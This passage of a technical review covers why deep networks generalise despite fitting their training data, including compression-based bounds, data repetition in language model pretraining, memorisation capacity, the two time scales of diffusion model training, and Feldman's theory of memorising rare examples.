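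If the model stays the same size, C falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training tokens. Finzi and colleagues let the model and the data grow together, as developers often do, so C stays constant and only the smaller terms shrink. They also estimated how much information the weights had absorbed by comparing the loss on each token during training with the final model's loss. This information grew roughly as the square root of n, so C would fall. The resulting bounds were looser for the models tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect this method to give tighter bounds at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate starts from the measured training curve, so it cannot explain the curve's shape, and Finzi and colleagues say it does not explain why the complexity is low.

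The guarantee applies to a rounded and smoothed version of the model. It covers only new next tokens in contexts from the training text and does not extend to new documents. Earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged its performance.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression to pretrained models trained further on tasks with checkable answers. It compresses only the change in the weights since pretraining, so the bound covers what the further training added and takes the pretrained model as given.

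### Whether established theory already explains exact fits

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that these older frameworks already account for the supposedly puzzling behaviour of networks. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial fits data on a line with a nearly straight line, and uses its higher terms only when the data require them. It can therefore fit pure noise and still predict well on structured data. The penalty favours simple functions without excluding complicated ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. Bounds with a prior suit this kind of model because they depend on the function that training finds. They also give different values for true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had required of any good measure of generalisation.

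Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this changes the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class of functions, but the newer explanations refer to the simplicity of a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation without an assumption about the data. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension. A small class of very complicated functions has as good a guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Whether a function is simple also depends on the language used to describe it. They argue that the compression bounds are tight only if the chosen code happens to give short descriptions to functions that fit the data.

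The reply understates what the theorem provides. The theorem requires independent examples and a code chosen in advance, but it does not assume that the trained network is compressible, which anyone can check by compressing the network and measuring the result. The classical theory is similar in that a small class guarantees a small gap between training and test error for any data, but a low training error only for suitable data.

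However, the theorem does not require the network's function to be simple. Suppose someone generates 1,000 networks with random weights before seeing the data and gives each a ten-bit code. If one of them fitted 50,000 images exactly, the bound would put its test error below 0.02%, however complicated its function was. The guarantee comes from the small number of short codes. In practice, none of the 1,000 would fit. The theorem also does not explain why trained networks that fit photographs have short descriptions in a code based on standard architectures. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of real data, the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues say the theory lacks.

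They discuss several ways to justify such an assumption. The most concrete comes from Batterman and Woodward, who argue that photographs share statistical regularities, including power laws, that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Such an explanation may not extend to other data, since Teney and colleagues found that the usual preference for simple functions works well for image classification but less well for tables of measurements.

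Wilson's numerical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but it uses a prior derived from part of the training set. Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, had argued that bounds of this type explain very little. The corresponding bound with a prior fixed in advance is 58.2%, and it applies to a compressed network. A guarantee for a simplified network does not necessarily hold for the original. In an example constructed by Nagarajan and Kolter, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few weights and a good bound, but they proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the full classifier.

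Neither position predicts the learning curve. That would require knowing how the length of a fitted network's description grows with the number of examples, which again depends on the data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues describe an approach that aims to predict average behaviour accurately instead of giving worst-case guarantees. The spectral formula for kernel regression achieves this, but it does not guarantee the test error of any individual network.

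## Language and diffusion models, which often stop short of an exact fit

Image classifiers usually train on the same images dozens of times, until they classify nearly all of them correctly. By contrast, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier large language models trained for a single epoch, which is one pass through the data. One exception was Galactica, a model for scientific text, which trained for 4.25 epochs.

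On a language model's first pass through its training data, every batch is new to it, so its loss on a batch before the update measures test loss. Training loss and test loss are therefore nearly equal. Both stay well above zero because a sentence can continue in many ways. To reach zero training loss, the model would have to memorise the continuation in each document.

Fresh text is running short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Fortune (2024) reported a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers would exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, call repetition "already widespread". Developers filter web text aggressively and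 then repeat the best parts, and the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and less common languages. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that models train on each text only once. The extent of repetition is hard to establish, because developers of leading models rarely publish it.

### Fresh images against repeated ones

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) measured how much worse an image classifier does when it reuses training examples instead of seeing new ones. They trained two copies of each network on CIFAR-5m, the large synthetic version of CIFAR-10. One copy trained for up to 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other for a single pass over up to 5 million. Both took the same number of steps, and both stopped if the first copy's training error fell to 1%. The researchers compared the copies' soft error, which is one minus the probability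 that a network assigns to the correct class.

The two copies had similar soft errors on test images, although one had trained on up to 100 times as many different images. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the soft errors were often within 3% of each other. If this gap is small, the test error of a nearly exact fit depends mainly on how quickly the network learns from fresh data. In one comparison, a convolutional network and a fully connected network that could compute all the same functions both came close to zero training error. The convolutional network did better on test images, and it had the same advantage when both networks trained on fresh images.

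This suggests another reason why test error falls as the sample grows. A network improves about as fast as it would on fresh images until it has almost fitted its sample, and after that its test error hardly changes. A larger sample takes longer to fit, so the network keeps improving for longer. A larger sample also narrows the gap between the two copies, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that the longer training mattered more.

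The gap was larger with small samples and without data augmentation, and it can be large in linear regression. The copies' test losses diverged sharply even when their soft errors matched, because the weights kept growing in the copy that reused its images. Repetition could therefore look much more harmful in language models, which are usually evaluated by loss, than it does here. The comparison does not explain why some networks learn faster than others from fresh data.

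### How many bits a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. If a model assigns probability p to a text, a standard code can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. If a text takes 160 bits to store with the reference model and 100 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it.

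Random data contains nothing general to learn, so any saving in bits is memorisation. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Small transformers memorised small collections completely. With larger collections, the number of memorised bits levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of weights. This averaged 3.51 bits per weight in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 in 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences.

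These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weight settings that store the most. They are also more than four times the 0.78 bits per weight reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, so capacity probably depends on the task and the training as well as the number of weights.

Even so, by this estimate a typical language model is far from an exact fit. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits. If 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token remain unpredictable even with good general knowledge, the text contains about 43 trillion unpredictable bits, 1,500 times as many as the model can store. No amount of repetition would bring its training loss to zero. On these assumptions, an exact fit is possible only with fewer than about 1.2 unique training tokens per weight.

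Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text and varied the size of the training set. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the training set exceeded that capacity. This is double descent with the interpolation threshold measured in bits. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to memorise every example has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. Linear regression has the same peak for a simpler reason, which is that fitting the last few examples requires large weights. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

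With very small training sets, the models could complete every training text from its first 32 tokens. With large training sets, they completed training texts about as often as unseen texts, so the successes came from generalisation. As the training set grew, it also became harder to tell from a model's loss whether a text had been in it. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, a standard test based on loss scored 0.96 with 19 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is guessing.

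Those results are averages over text without duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text word for word when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data and when the prompt is longer. A model can therefore memorise particular passages without coming close to fitting its whole training set.

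### What repeated text is worth

A few extra passes are almost as good as new text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a test loss only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion. They summarised their results by an effective amount of data,

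effective tokens = U × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−R/15))],

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16.

The formula implies that further passes never do harm. In practice, test loss eventually rises, and Muennighoff and colleagues note that their formula greatly underestimates the loss of such runs, including one with 44 passes. Lovelace and colleagues instead treat repeated text as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

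R × (number of weights) / U.

Doubling the model's size or halving the text therefore doubles the harm from each repeat. This version fits better, even on the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, and it changes the best choice of model size and number of passes. For 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget, a fuller version of the penalty gave an optimum of 2.2 billion weights and three passes, while the older formula gave 950 million weights and seven passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had a perplexity of 17.7, equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely next tokens, and the smaller one had a perplexity of 19.3.

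Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without assuming a formula for it. For each training run that repeated text, they found how much fresh text would have given the same loss in one pass. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, counting repeats, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. For a fixed amount of distinct text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. Whether the common advice that four passes are safe holds therefore depends on the size of the model and the amount of text.

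Repeating the training text can do harm well before an exact fit is possible. If a model trains on 20 tokens per weight in total, four or five passes leave at least four different tokens per weight, more than the model can store by the estimate above. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher test loss than the single pass.

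How text is repeated also matters. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, replaying blocks of text several times in a row did more harm than spreading the repeats out. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated only part of the data and found that test loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. A likely reason is that when passages are repeated very often, the repeated data contains few distinct passages, so it takes up little of the model's capacity even though it makes up a large part of training.

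### What regularisation and ensembles recover

Kim and colleagues studied overparameterised language models. They trained on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power, and their largest model had 1.4 billion weights, or seven per token. With standard settings, test loss eventually rose with more passes over the data. It also rose with model size, and the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million even though they tuned the number of passes for each.

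Much stronger weight decay removed this problem. The best setting for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and test loss then fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues point out that this agrees with the theory of linear regression, where a tuned penalty removes the double-descent peak. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the loss further. The table gives the lowest test loss Kim and colleagues estimate for each method, and how many times as much text the standard method would need to match it.

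| Method | Lowest test loss (nats per token) | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | – |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensembles, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows extrapolate to infinite size. Among the models trained, the best single model was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much data, and an ensemble of five was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much, so most of the gain does not depend on extrapolation.

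Models worked best in a large ensemble when they were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model. Each model was more overfitted as a result, but averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between models. A single model can keep most of the ensemble's benefit. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its test loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best regularised model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble.

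They repeated the estimates for samples of up to 1.6 billion tokens. For all three methods, the loss above its estimated floor fell with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24, somewhat larger than the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from the statistics of other text. Better regularisation seems to have the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant, without changing how quickly further data helps. But each curve is based on only four sample sizes.

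Other studies also found that regularisation makes repeated text more useful. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a training task in which the model predicts the next token with random parts of the input hidden. They estimate that this has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much text.

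After pretraining, developers often fine-tune language models on much smaller collections, which the models can fit exactly. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over a few long worked solutions with one pass over a larger collection, for the same number of updates. Many passes can give better results, and the improvement coincides with full memorisation of the training examples. The paper leaves the reason as an open problem.

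### Two time scales in diffusion models

For diffusion models, which generate images, an exact fit would be useless. In training, the network receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The best possible reconstruction for a finite training set is an average of the training images, each weighted by

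e^(−s²/2v),

where s is the distance from the noisy image to the training image and v is the variance of the noise. Suppose the training images are single pixels with values 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noisy value is 0.4. The weight on 0 is then about 22,000 times the weight on 1, so the reconstruction is almost exactly 0. A model that minimised its training loss completely would therefore only copy its training images.

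Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training usually produces good new images long before it reaches that point. They trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images n. Copying began after about 300n steps, which gives the following times:

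| Training images | Good new images | Copying begins |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 steps | 150,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 100,000 steps | 1.2 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the quality had reached its best.

Larger samples do not seem to delay copying merely because each image is repeated less often. Each step used 512 images, so after 300n steps the network had used every image about 150,000 times, whatever the sample size. But when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole sample at every step, so that each image was used once per step for any n, the time at which copying began was still proportional to n. Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time the network took to learn and the time before it began copying.

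They explain the two times with a random-feature model, which learns each direction at a rate set by its eigenvalue. When the model has many more features than training examples, the eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. The model learns the overall structure of the data through the large ones, which do not depend on n. It fits individual examples through the small ones, which takes time proportional to n. Stopping training between the two times gives good images without copying. If n exceeds the number of features, the model can no longer memorise the sample, however long it trains.

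The order is the reverse of grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later. The face experiments used small images, networks of 1 to 16 million weights and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Training with Adam on artificial data produced the same two time scales in far fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge that large image generators reproduce some of their training images, so a large training set does not prevent all copying.

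### Why fitting rare examples can be necessary

Memorising a label can help a classifier, even though copying a training image is a failure for a diffusion model. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) considers data made up of many groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and very many are rare, so even a large sample contains many groups with only one example. If a model cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to fit the example.

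Some of these single examples come from groups so rare that they will hardly ever occur again. Others come from groups with a frequency of around 1/n, which together make up a substantial share of new inputs. One example is not enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a model that ignores the useless examples also loses the useful ones. Feldman proved that

expected test error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted),

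where τ is the average frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the sample.

Feldman's numerical case has 50,000 groups, ten classes and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of the i-th most common group proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and τ is 0.47/n. The best possible test error is about 15%, and a model that guesses on the single examples instead of fitting them adds about 7 percentage points. The same calculation at other sample sizes gives a learning curve:

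| Examples | Single examples, share of sample | Test error, everything fitted | Test error, guessing on single examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 15.3% | 22.6% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 5.4% |

The training error is zero throughout the third column, and the test error falls because a larger sample includes more of the groups. The model makes the extreme assumption that one group's label provides no information about another's, and it also assumes that labels are correct. With noisy labels, Feldman's argument for fitting a single example still applies if its observed label is the most likely one, but it does not justify fitting a wrong label that many similar examples contradict.

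Theories of benign overfitting explain when an exact fit does no harm, but a regularised model would do as well in the same conditions. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) therefore tests whether memorisation helps. It defines an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network classifies the example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet and compared, for each image, the networks trained with it and those trained without it, because removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

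About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random set. The difference is modest, but it is surprising that removing these images does more harm, since they include many outliers and mislabelled images. On MNIST, where the images vary much less, memorisation played a much smaller part.

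Feldman and Zhang also searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, and the two images usually looked alike. Of the 1,462 test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image, as the theory predicts for rare groups. The experiment confirms that memorising single examples helps, but the 1,462 images are only 2.9% of the test set, so the effect measured here accounts for only a small part of the network's accuracy.
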